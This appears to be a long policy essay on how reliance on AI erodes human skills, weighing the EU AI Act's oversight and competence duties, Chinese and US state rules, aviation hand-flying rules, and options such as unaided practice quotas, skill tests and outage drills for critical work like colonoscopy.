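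A government can reduce the harm from delay by piloting a measure at a few sites. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, treats a pilot as a limited expense that provides knowledge and leaves the larger decision open. The decision stays open only if the firm can stop the pilot. A hospital that reassigns its senior staff during a pilot of new software, for example, has already made much of the larger decision.

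**Rules may become entrenched.** A requirement to practise without software gains supporters, just as software does, including the companies that sell simulators and the examiners who run the tests. Existing professionals may also like a difficult test because it keeps out competitors. London still tests its taxi drivers on their knowledge of the city's streets, as it has since 1865, although every driver can now use satellite navigation.

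An expiry clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the rule's supporters have to argue for keeping it. This does not guarantee a serious review. Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A rule can also expire too soon. If a skill takes ten years to disappear, a rule that lapses after three will probably look unnecessary whether or not it works. The law should therefore fund a test of how well people perform the skill without AI, starting when the rule takes effect, and set the expiry date for when the results are due.

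**Rules may override adults' choices.** Doing so for their own good is paternalism. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. On that view, the government should not make an office worker draft emails without AI, even if the worker's writing deteriorates. In *What Will We Be as We Atrophy?*, Aflatooni (2026) also worries about declining skills but proposes schooling for the young and leaves adults to decide how they use AI.

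Skill requirements for doctors and power station operators do not depend on paternalism, because the people at risk are patients and customers. Doctors already have to meet such requirements before they may treat anyone. Another reason to intervene is that when people lose skills, some of the harm falls on others. Because of this harm, in the model in *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), people use more AI than would be best for everyone when it replaces their abilities. But the model assumes that the harm exists, so a government cannot use it to identify which uses of AI cause it.

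The experiments with logic puzzles and the board game suggest that people also judge their unaided ability badly. That is a good reason to offer adults a cheap, private way to test themselves, but not to force them to practise. Pilot schemes, review dates and expiry clauses do not resolve the objection to compulsion, because even a temporary restriction overrides the choices of the people under it.

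### Three skills that machines took over

When calculators became cheap in the 1970s and 1980s, schools kept teaching arithmetic. Brookings describes the solution as teaching children to calculate by hand first, then introducing calculators once they can recognise a wrong answer. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies and found that calculators, used alongside ordinary teaching, generally improved pupils' pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine, where sustained use seemed to do harm. The fourth-grade result supports Brookings' emphasis on early schooling, but the overall result is evidence against assuming that a tool that does the work must prevent learning.

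Brookings gives three reasons why AI is a harder case than calculators. Unlike a calculator, AI can give wrong answers confidently. A pupil using a calculator must still decide whether to add or subtract, but AI makes that decision too. And AI can spare a student a whole essay, not just a few seconds of arithmetic, so students are more tempted to skip the work. More accurate AI would weaken only the first reason.

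Society has largely allowed map reading to decline. A driver whose satellite navigation fails can follow road signs or ask somebody, and usually loses only a little time. A hill walker whose phone dies in fog, though, may be in danger within hours. It makes sense to teach hill walkers to use a map and compass, but that is no reason to test every motorist.

The US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, the method of working out a ship's position from the sun and stars, in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning had made it seem obsolete. But celestial navigation still works when an enemy jams satellite signals. Jordan (2026), in *Human Agency in the Age of AI*, dates the Navy's return to the training to 2015 and presents it as a matter of national security.

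The Navy could easily reverse its decision because civilian ship's officers still had to learn celestial navigation for their licences, which kept teachers and textbooks available. The episode shows the value of a small reserve of people with the skill, but it also counts against the claim that every lost skill is hard to recover.

### Choosing which skills to protect

These cases suggest five questions about any skill. How much damage would follow if the AI failed? How much time would people have to recover the skill before that damage became serious? Do they need the skill to notice the AI's mistakes? Do other skills depend on it? And is it worth something to the person who has it, apart from its usefulness at work?

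| | Arithmetic | Map reading | Celestial navigation | Finding polyps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage if the tool fails | Usually small | Small on roads, serious on mountains | Severe in a war | Missed cancers |
| Time to recover | Ample, since calculators are easy to replace | Ample on roads, hours on mountains | Little once a war has begun | Days or weeks before delayed screening does harm |
| Needed to check the tool | Yes, to notice absurd answers | Sometimes | Yes, to detect a false position | Yes, unless another test would reveal the error |
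| Foundation for other skills | Yes, for mathematics | Uncertain | Little | Probably, for trainees |
| Worth to the person | Some | Some | Little for most officers | Little outside work |
| Reasonable response | Teach every child | Teach people who need it | Train some officers | Keep enough doctors in practice, and test them |

A government needs to consider damage and recovery time together. If an AI failure would be severe but leave a year to prepare, a country may need only a few teachers and a tested plan. If people would have to take over within minutes, they must already be in practice.

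Jordan sorts whole fields by consequence, placing nuclear command in the top tier and clinical medicine in a second tier of "consequential but recoverable" work. This is too coarse for medicine, which includes both routine screening and emergencies in which a patient could die within the hour. A regulator would do better to classify individual tasks.

People's need to check an AI's work can justify protecting a skill even when outages are harmless. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that society may accept losing the ability to drive in return for safety and convenience, but should not accept losing the ability to do science, because people must be able to evaluate an unexpected result from an AI. This argument is weaker where human judgment is not the only check available. For example, a mathematician can verify some AI-written proofs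 with separate software, and a laboratory test may show that a diagnosis was wrong.

Schools should teach the skills that support many others, so that pupils learn them before relying on AI. Reading and basic reasoning clearly qualify. Regulators should be suspicious when a profession claims that everything it teaches is foundational, since almost any exercise can be defended that way.

### If the tool is dependable, has anything been lost?

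Somebody who always has a reliable calculator seems no worse off for being slow at long division. FindLaw's reference article on path dependence notes that economists use "lock-in" only for dependence that shuts out something better, since otherwise everyone would count as locked in to eating and breathing. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook and consults it constantly. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory. On this view, a person working with AI may have moved an ability into the AI without losing it.

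For many skills the objection holds, and a government should not intervene. But Otto always has his notebook with him, and nobody else can rewrite it overnight, whereas most current AI depends on a supplier that can change it and a network that can fail.

Greater reliability does not necessarily solve this problem. As *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) notes, more reliable systems erode the abilities that people need when the systems fail. Suppose an AI fails once a year, and staff who are used to this keep the damage to 1 unit. A better version fails once in ten years, but by then nobody can cope and the damage is 20 units, so the average damage per year rises from 1 unit to 2. The better AI may still be worth having for its benefits in the other nine years, and those benefits could pay for keeping some of the staff in practice.

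Some people also value being able to do things themselves. Someone who loves writing may lose something important by letting AI write, even if the AI never fails. Adults can decide whether that matters to them, and a government has little basis for overruling them. But a child who never learns to write cannot make that choice later on equal terms. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off options before a child is old enough to choose among them. That gives schools a reason to teach some skills that pupils may never need at work.

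## What do AI laws already require?

AI laws in the European Union, China and several American states require companies to put people in charge of some AI systems, to warn users about risks, or to keep AI out of certain decisions. None of the laws described below expressly requires people to remain able to do their work without AI. A few American measures may still help people keep that ability, because they reserve particular tasks for humans.

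At least one American law directly addresses AI addiction. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. Chalkidis and Søgaard overlook this law when they claim that only recent Chinese legislation directly addresses deskilling and AI addiction. They also seem to overstate how directly the Chinese rules address deskilling, since those rules are mainly about emotional dependence.

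They also argue that the EU's ban on subliminal techniques would not cover addiction, because developers do not intend it. This is less certain than they suggest, since the ban also covers subliminal techniques that have the effect of distorting people's behaviour, even if developers do not intend this. But a regulator would still have to prove that a chatbot used such a technique and was likely to cause significant harm, which would be difficult for a product people simply find convenient.

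### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed rules for high-risk systems, which include AI in many regulated products and AI used in areas such as education and criminal proceedings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports that the European Commission expected these to make up 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market. Polyp-detecting software would normally be high-risk, because it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale, but a chat assistant that helps programmers write code normally would not be.

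The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text after the July 2026 amendment, requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, "remain aware" of automation bias, reject the system's output and stop it. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, two competent people must usually confirm it separately.

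As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. They object that the duty falls only on the provider, although research traces automation bias partly to conditions in the organisation using the system. For example, a software company can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop a hospital from booking so many patients that doctors have no time to look for what the software missed.

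Awareness of automation bias also does little to help someone who has lost the skill. A doctor who knows about the bias may look twice at a patch the AI did not mark and still not recognise a polyp. The European Parliament raised a related concern while the law was being drafted. In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, it warned that people relying on AI "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills". The recitals of the final Act, which explain its purposes, do not repeat the warning.

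The European Commission's *Article 26* applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A deployer such as a hospital must give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". This clause is the closest the Act comes to protecting skill, but it does not define competence or require anybody to test it.

Article 26 also does not require organisations to stay able to work without AI, even though they may need to do so to comply with it. If a hospital has reason to believe that its software presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must report this and stop using the software. A department that is locked in, because its doctors can no longer work well unaided, would then have to break the law, examine patients badly or stop examining them.

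### A weaker literacy duty and later deadlines

Article 4 of the Act is about AI literacy, roughly the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. It has applied since February 2025 and covers ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, reduced this to a duty to take measures that "support the development of AI literacy". Organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of AI literacy. According to the regulation's recitals, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a particular burden on smaller ones.

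Even the original duty was about understanding AI rather than being able to work without it, so changing it has a limited effect on AI lock-in. A doctor could pass a course on how polyp-detecting software works and still be unable to find polyps without the software.

The regulation postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists by area, such as education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

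Some hospitals may wait longer, because the high-risk rules will apply to a system already on sale before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the manufacturer can keep selling new units of the same model. Software companies revise their products often, so many systems will probably come under the rules eventually. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, and this deadline may cover many public hospitals.

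The Commission can also limit Article 14 for products such as medical devices where existing product law protects people at least as well. Machinery now falls largely outside the Act, and the Commission must instead write the Act's main design requirements, including human oversight, into machinery law. It does not have to carry over Article 26, so a factory that relies on AI as a safety component in a machine may have no duty under the Act to put competent people in charge of the AI.

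### China's rules on human-like AI

Five Chinese agencies published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The Measures took effect on 15 July. Their stated purposes include healthy development of the industry, national security and the protection of people's rights (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that had become more prominent before the agencies acted.

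Most public information in English about reminders and time limits comes from the December 2025 draft. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it would require makers of companion apps to regularly tell users that they were talking to an AI, and to ask them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Companies would also have to build systems to assess users' emotions. Chalkidis and Søgaard say the Measures include a quota on usage time, which would be much stricter, since a user can dismiss a reminder and keep talking. The agencies may have changed these provisions before adopting the final version. Article 13 of that version requires providers to promptly identify security risks to users and respond to them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*.

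The Measures do not appear to cover skills at work, except perhaps incidentally. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the draft covered services to the public that simulate human personality, thinking and communication, or that interact with people emotionally. That would exclude a hospital's polyp-detecting software, but it might include a chatbot with a friendly manner, and some people use such chatbots for work.

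Even for a chatbot that did qualify, time spent using it is a poor measure of lost practice. An accountant who hands over a day's calculations in ten minutes would never see a two-hour reminder, but a student who works through problems with an AI tutor for three hours would. Time limits make more sense for loneliness and compulsive use, where the hours themselves may be part of the harm.

### Human review in American states

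American lawmakers have mostly approached AI sector by sector. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026), an overview for the Social Science Research Council, sorts their laws and bills by how much they leave to humans. The table adds an assessment of whether each example would keep people practiced at doing the work themselves.

| What people must or may do | Example | Status in Khan's overview | Does it keep people in practice? |
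|---|---|---|---|
| Take some part in critical criminal justice decisions | Virginia HB 1642 | Law (2025) | Not necessarily |
| Review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit | Washington HB 5395 | Law (2026) | Only if the physician examines the case afresh |
| Override clinical software when that is best for the patient | Federal Right to Override Act | Bill | Not if they rarely override it |
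| Gather their own evidence before a decision about an employee | California SB 947 | Bill | Yes, in gathering and weighing evidence |
| Carry out nursing assessments, care plans and triage | Illinois SB 3702 | Bill | Yes, if AI does not do most of the thinking |
| Deny healthcare benefits without using an algorithm | Texas SB 815 | Law (2025) | Yes |

A law can require human review without requiring that the review be careful. Khan notes that some bills would excuse a business from disclosing its use of AI if a person has reviewed the result, so even a cursory review could exempt the business. Kentucky's SB 4, a 2025 law on AI in the public sector, makes human review depend on the level of risk or the kind of use.

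A right to override is stronger, because the worker can act on a disagreement. But workers may hesitate to use it if their employer measures them on speed or blames them for mistakes. An earlier version of California's SB 1011, a bill on critical infrastructure, would have banned performance measures that might push workers into accepting the AI's recommendations. Another California bill, AB 2575, would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. Both ideas could help workers who have already noticed an error, but neither would make them more likely to notice it.

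Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", not an AI, may decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. This requirement resembles Article 26 in Europe but is more specific, because it ties competence to the medical question rather than the software. However, it does not require a reviewer who reads AI summaries all day to show, five years later, that they could assess a patient's records without AI.

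The Texas law and the Illinois bill would protect skills better than most of the others, although Khan presents them mainly as protecting jobs and essential tasks. If nobody may use an algorithm to deny a benefit, people have to keep making those judgments. This is a crude way to preserve a skill because it gives up whatever the AI would have contributed. That may be acceptable for denying treatment, where an automated error can leave a sick person without care, but a ban on software that finds polyps would be much harder to defend.

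### Human oversight without skill

The legal scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that human oversight rules can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and often defer to it or override it at the wrong times. Having a human involved also makes a faulty system look acceptable, and people blame that human when the system fails.

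Green's criticism applies even to overseers who keep their skills, because a fully skilled doctor can still trust the software too much. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 World Economic Forum article, adds that overseers may also lose their skills. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

A better system also gives its overseer fewer chances to catch its mistakes. Suppose a doctor's patients have 50 polyps a month. If the software misses 10% of them, the doctor has five chances a month to find one it missed. If the software improves and misses only 1%, the doctor has one chance every two months. The patients are safer overall, but the doctor gets less practice at finding what the software misses, which is the part of the job the law relies on.

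The article's evidence for automation bias is stronger than its evidence for lost skill. It cites flight simulator studies in which pilots who knew how to fly had error rates of around 55%, even though they had the information they needed to catch the error. It also cites tests on which AI has overtaken human experts, but these show that AI has improved, not that the experts have got worse. It gives no measurements to support its claim that many overseers could no longer do the work themselves, and the Norwegian colonoscopy study found no significant decline.

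Whether or not skills decline, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires a check that would reveal a decline. A hospital could appoint a competent doctor in 2028, keep the certificate on file, and not know in 2035 whether the doctor could still find what the software misses.

Green would shift the burden of proof to public agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works, and the public or its representatives would then review the case. For a hospital, useful evidence would include how often its doctors catch errors planted in the software's output. This would test automation bias and skill together, which an exam taken without the software cannot do. Requiring every hospital to do this for every product would be slow and expensive.

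### Could regulators enforce competence more strictly?

Article 26 may already require organisations to make sure their overseers keep their skills. Overseers must have the "necessary" competence, and Article 14 indicates what they need it for, including noticing anomalies and rejecting bad output. A doctor who can't find polyps unaided can't notice one that the software missed. Article 26 also requires overseers to "have" this competence, which suggests they must keep it after they are appointed. On this reading, a hospital whose doctors had lost the skill would be breaking the law once Article 26 applied to it, and could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

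European regulators' approach to data protection gives this reading some support. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. According to the World Economic Forum, regulators do not accept a token human review as a way around this restriction. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

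Competence would also be easier to prove than awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it is hard to show that automation bias affected a decision, partly because the right decision may be unknown. An examiner can avoid that problem by giving doctors recorded colonoscopies in which the polyps are already known and counting how many they find. The result would show whether the hospital had put a competent person in charge, though not why a doctor missed a particular polyp in the past.

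The wording could also support a looser reading. Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. If the provider's instructions mention only a short training course, a hospital could argue that a doctor who has taken it is competent. Courts have not had to choose between the readings, because the duty does not yet apply.

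The Commission could settle much of this without a new law. The July amendment added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines. It could use them to explain that competence includes finding errors without the system's help, and that organisations should check this ability regularly for tasks where a missed error could seriously hurt someone. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI, which would allow the requirement to change with the evidence. Guidelines are not binding in the way the Act is, but hospitals would learn from them what an inspector is likely to look for, and the Commission has time to write them before August 2028.

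Strict enforcement would protect the skills of overseers better than it would protect fallback capacity. In colonoscopy the two largely coincide, because the doctor holding the camera oversees the software. In a radiology department, however, software might read most scans while two experienced radiologists check its work, which could satisfy even a strict inspector. If the department once needed twenty people to read its scans, those two could not cope with an outage. Its trainees might also never learn to read a scan alone. Article 26 leaves other duties under national law in place, so a country could separately require hospitals to keep more people in practice.

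## What could be required of organisations that use AI in critical work?

A government could require an organisation to do some of its work without AI, test its staff without it, rehearse an outage, and keep enough qualified people to get through a real one. Tests and rehearsals are the easiest to justify, because they show whether the organisation could cope and disrupt little of its ordinary work. A fixed quota of unaided work is harder to defend where patients or passengers would bear the risk. Airlines have faced a similar problem since autopilots took over most of their flying. The US aviation regulator requires pilots to practise flying by hand in simulators, but mostly only encourages it on passenger flights.

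Work is critical if a failure could kill people or cut off an essential service before staff had time to retrain. The table shows how each requirement could apply to such work.

| Requirement | Who must comply | What they record | Who checks | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of unaided practice | The organisation, for each person who may have to work without AI | Which cases each person did with the AI off, and the results | A safety regulator, using the software's own logs | Staff switch the AI off only for easy cases |
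| Periodic unaided tests | The organisation, which must retrain anyone who fails before relying on them | Errors missed, false alarms and time taken | An outside examiner who chooses the cases | Staff rehearse a familiar set of cases |
| Drills with the AI off | The organisation and its senior managers | Cases completed, delays, mistakes and who took part | An inspector who picks the day | Managers pick a quiet day and bring in extra staff |
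| Fallback plan with enough qualified staff | The organisation, with duties for its suppliers written into their contracts | Who on each shift can work unaided, and how the last drill went | The regulator, by comparing the plan with rosters and test results | The plan names people who have left or lost the skill |

### Do pilots lose the ability to fly by hand?

Senior officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that airline pilots use automated systems 90 percent of the time, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. The officials admitted that no industry-wide data supported the figure.

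In a 2014 study by the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

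FAA safety material cites this study as showing that such cognitive skills "erode quickly" without practice. But Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they could not measure how quickly the skills erode.

Physical skill may be less durable than their results suggest. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported on 126 airline pilots who flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots followed the correct path less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. The two studies' results may differ because Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations from the ideal path, which a pilot can make while still flying safely.

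This is some of the best evidence that recent practice preserves a skill, though the pilots were not randomly assigned to long or short routes. Long-haul pilots also make few landings in a month, so they would get little practice even without an autopilot. The mental tasks in Casner's study are the closer comparison for most uses of AI.

Pilots are poor judges of whether they have practised enough. In a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study described by the DOT Office of Inspector General, 80 percent of 30 experienced US airline pilots said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. On a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, the pilots' average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs. Without earlier scores, the study cannot prove that their skills had declined, but the hand flying they did had not kept them up to standard.

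One likely reason is that they were tested on basic instruments alone, while in everyday flying by hand pilots often use a flight director, a display that shows them which way to steer. A rule for hospitals would also have to specify which aids must be off, because a doctor might switch off the software that marks polyps but leave on another program that points out parts of the bowel the camera has missed.

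### What aviation regulators require and what they only advise

Most of what the FAA has published about flying by hand is advice. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a notice also known as SAFO 13002, reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), or SAFO 17007, encouraged pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and left the captain to decide when, after considering factors such as weather, traffic and fatigue. It also told airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours a month, "unless based on scientific evidence".

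The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats the warning about quotas and states that its guidance is not legally binding. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013), from the European regulator EASA, likewise describes its recommendations as not mandatory.

The binding rules mostly cover simulator training. *Pilots*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), requires airlines to train every pilot in certain manoeuvres in an advanced flight simulator. These include flying by hand at low speed, with unreliable airspeed readings, and through an instrument departure and arrival. The FAA published the rule in 2013 but gave airlines until 2019 to comply.

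A separate US rule does set a quota. An airline cannot normally use a pilot unless the pilot has made three take-offs and three landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. The pilot may do these in an approved simulator. The rule ensures recent experience, but it does not count time spent flying by hand.

The World Economic Forum article on oversight recommends that organisations require structured practice without AI, "just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot". In the United States, pilots must do this in simulator training, but the FAA only encourages it on passenger flights. Park and colleagues claim that the FAA's notices recommend more manual flying during cruise and so amount to a mandatory practice policy, but the notices are voluntary. The 2013 notice also discourages flying by hand in the high-altitude airspace where airliners usually cruise, because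 airlines must use the autopilot there to keep aircraft safely apart.

The FAA had good reason to be wary of quotas. A pilot who was two hours short at the end of the month might fly by hand in bad weather to make up the time. But a policy that leaves manual flying to discretion can almost rule it out in practice. One airline the auditors visited told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Its senior managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

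### Did the advice work?

The FAA did not find out whether its 2013 notice had led to more manual flying. When the DOT Office of Inspector General visited nine randomly selected airlines, two were discouraging pilots from flying by hand in normal conditions. Only two of the nine analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. None of the initial simulator programmes the auditors reviewed specified how long pilots should practise flying by hand, and one airline encouraged crews to use full automation even in the simulator.

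The auditors recommended standards for judging whether pilots got enough manual practice. The FAA agreed and replied that its 2013 training rule already covered this. The auditors left the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the additional manoeuvres would be enough.

Later inquiries also focused on what airlines do and know. FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* proposed a survey of airline managers about the 2017 notice. According to FAA's *Survey of Industry’s Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007* (2022), the survey was meant to find out how airlines had built the advice into their flying and training. The answers could show that every airline had a policy, but not whether any pilot flew better. In a separate survey of 23 airlines, reported in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, 30% said they knew little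 about how well their pilots could fly by hand.

Flying has become very safe over the same decades, but partly because of automation, so the safety record does not show that the FAA's advice worked. A government that copied this approach for AI would not know whether it was effective. It could better judge a rule's effect by measuring how well staff perform without AI before the rule starts, and by introducing the rule in some hospitals earlier than in others.

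Hospitals would also find it harder than airlines to comply with a rule on unaided practice. Airlines already have realistic simulators, instructors and recorded data from every flight. A hospital may have none of these for the work its AI does, and its software supplier may control the logs. Any such rule should therefore require suppliers to give their customers a record of when the AI was on.

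### How much unaided practice would be enough?

The FAA does not rule out a quota if scientific evidence supports it, and Park and colleagues try to provide such evidence for AI. They ran the simulation described earlier with an AI of ability 0.9. People started with a skill of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the table shows their skill at the end.

| Work that people must do without AI | Final skill | Compared with no rule |
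|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 | |
| 10% | 0.218 | 37% higher |
| 20% | 0.305 | 92% higher |
| 30% | 0.418 | 163% higher |
| 40% | 0.528 | 232% higher |

Park and colleagues recommend the 20% rule, which they compare to one day without AI in a five-day week. They correctly report that it preserves 92% more capability than no rule, but so little remains without a rule that simulated people under the 20% rule still lose over 60% of the skill they started with. Only the 40% rule takes them above 0.5, the level that Park and colleagues treat as the threshold for resilience, so the recommended rule does not meet their own standard.

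Even 0.305 may be an overestimate. According to the model's first equation, someone who does a fifth of the work alone and delegates the rest eventually falls below 0.01. The difference probably comes from settings that only the simulation includes.

The estimate of lost output is also doubtful. Park and colleagues assume that people get about 20% less done on a day without AI, so one such day would reduce the week's output by 4% and two by 8%. But on the model's scale, a person with a skill of 0.305 would be replacing an AI with an ability of 0.9. Someone whose skill had deteriorated that much would surely lose more than a fifth of their output on a day without AI.

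The simulation therefore doesn't justify 20%, 40% or any other quota for a real profession. The right amount of practice probably differs between tasks, since a doctor who performs a procedure every day may need less dedicated practice than one who performs it twice a month. A trial could find the right amount for a particular task by randomly assigning staff to different amounts of practice and testing them a year later.

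Any minimum amount of unaided work should apply to each person rather than to a department's average. The FAA warns that on long flights with extra crew, some pilots get few chances to handle the aircraft. In a hospital, one doctor could do enough unaided examinations to meet the required average while the other doctors did none.

### What unaided practice could cost patients

Suppose polyp-detecting software raises the share of patients in whom doctors find a growth from 25% to 30%. A hospital performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year, and a rule requires its doctors to do 20% of them without the software. In those 200 patients, they would find growths in 50 instead of 60, so about 10 patients a year would go home with a growth that doctors would have found with the software. Most such growths never become cancer, but some of them do.

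The risk of an outage would not justify the growths missed because of this rule. Suppose that without practice the doctors' unaided detection rate would drop to 20%, and that the software fails for one month in ten years. The hospital examines about 83 patients in that month, and practised doctors would find growths in about four more of them than unpractised doctors would. Over the same ten years, the rule would cause doctors to miss growths in about 100 patients.

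The rule makes more sense if the doctors' own skill also matters when the software is on. It may, because doctors still steer the camera and can notice growths that the software misses. If losing skill lowered detection with the software from 30% to 29%, doctors would find growths in 290 patients a year with or without the rule. If it lowered detection further, the rule would help more patients than it harmed. The doctors in Budzyń's Polish study did find fewer adenomas with the software than before they had it, but other changes at the hospitals could explain this.

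Practice on simulators or recorded examinations puts no patient at risk, but the skill may not carry over to real patients. A doctor who searches a recording for polyps practises recognising them without practising how to move the camera to look behind a fold. A 2018 Cochrane review of 18 trials found that virtual-reality simulators could help beginners early in their endoscopy training. It did not find enough evidence to say whether simulators could replace ordinary training, and results from beginners are a poor guide to what experienced doctors need to stay in practice. Even so, a government should require simulated practice before it requires doctors to withhold a useful tool from patients, just as the FAA has pilots practise dangerous manoeuvres in simulators.

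Another option is a second reading, in which the doctor examines the patient unaided and the software then checks the result. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each scan. If software replaced one of them, the remaining radiologist could read every scan before seeing the software's answer. The radiologist would then get practice from every scan, and patients would still benefit from the software.

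This is harder in colonoscopy, because the software has to check before the doctor withdraws the camera. If it found a missed polyp on the recording afterwards, the patient would need another procedure. If a second look during the examination added five minutes to each of the 200 examinations, the total would be about 17 hours, enough for roughly 22 examinations of 45 minutes. At a 30% detection rate, about seven patients with growths would have to wait longer. That is probably better than missing growths in ten patients, but the hospital could avoid the delay by paying for more staff time.

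### Testing staff without AI

A test takes less time than continual practice and could show who needs practice. If a doctor can still find nearly every polyp in recorded examinations without the software, there is little reason to make that doctor stop using it for a fifth of patients. A rule could therefore require regular tests for everyone in a critical role and extra practice only for those who fall below the standard.

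A longer test is better at telling good doctors from weak ones. Suppose a good doctor finds 90% of polyps and a weak one finds 75%. On a test with 20 polyps and a pass mark of 17, the good doctor has an 87% chance of passing and the weak one has a 23% chance. On a test with 60 polyps and a pass mark of 50, those chances become 97% and 9%. A short annual test would fail too many competent doctors and pass too many who had lost the skill. A hospital could spread the cases over the year, so that nobody had to sit one long exam.

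People being tested will use whatever help the rules allow. One pilot who examines others on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during evaluations, to reduce the risk of a mistake. The rules have to forbid such help explicitly, or the test will measure how well people work with the help.

Familiar tests can also give false reassurance. In *Flightpath Management*, the FAA says many required hand-flying exercises are so well known and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's true skill. It suggests less predictable tasks, such as flying an approach by eye from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. Tests for doctors would likewise need new cases each year, including some with no polyps, so that nobody could do well by marking every shadow as a polyp.

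Even a good test measures what people can do when they are trying, so it may miss somebody who still has the skill but has stopped looking carefully during ordinary work. Airport security services check for this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. Hospitals could do something similar by adding scans with known findings to a radiologist's ordinary list, as long as nobody could confuse them with a real patient's records.

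Supervising a working AI is a different skill from doing the work unaided, so an unaided test does not measure it. In aviation, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that only 5 of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring, although a 1994 study had found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents. The auditors asked for measures that airlines could use to assess pilots' monitoring. The FAA would not base training on such measures and offered to define pilots' monitoring duties instead. To assess both skills, an organisation could add the test with planted errors described earlier.

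The consequences of failing a test should be mild enough that people have little reason to cheat. If failing meant dismissal, staff would press for easy tests, and a hospital short of doctors would readily agree. Retraining followed by a second test would protect patients without giving staff and hospitals a reason to hide the problem. The regulator should be able to see individual scores but could publish only the results for whole departments.

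### Drills with the AI switched off

A drill shows whether the whole organisation can do the task, which a test of one person cannot. For example, it shows whether staff know how to book patients when the scheduling system is down and who decides which cases to postpone.

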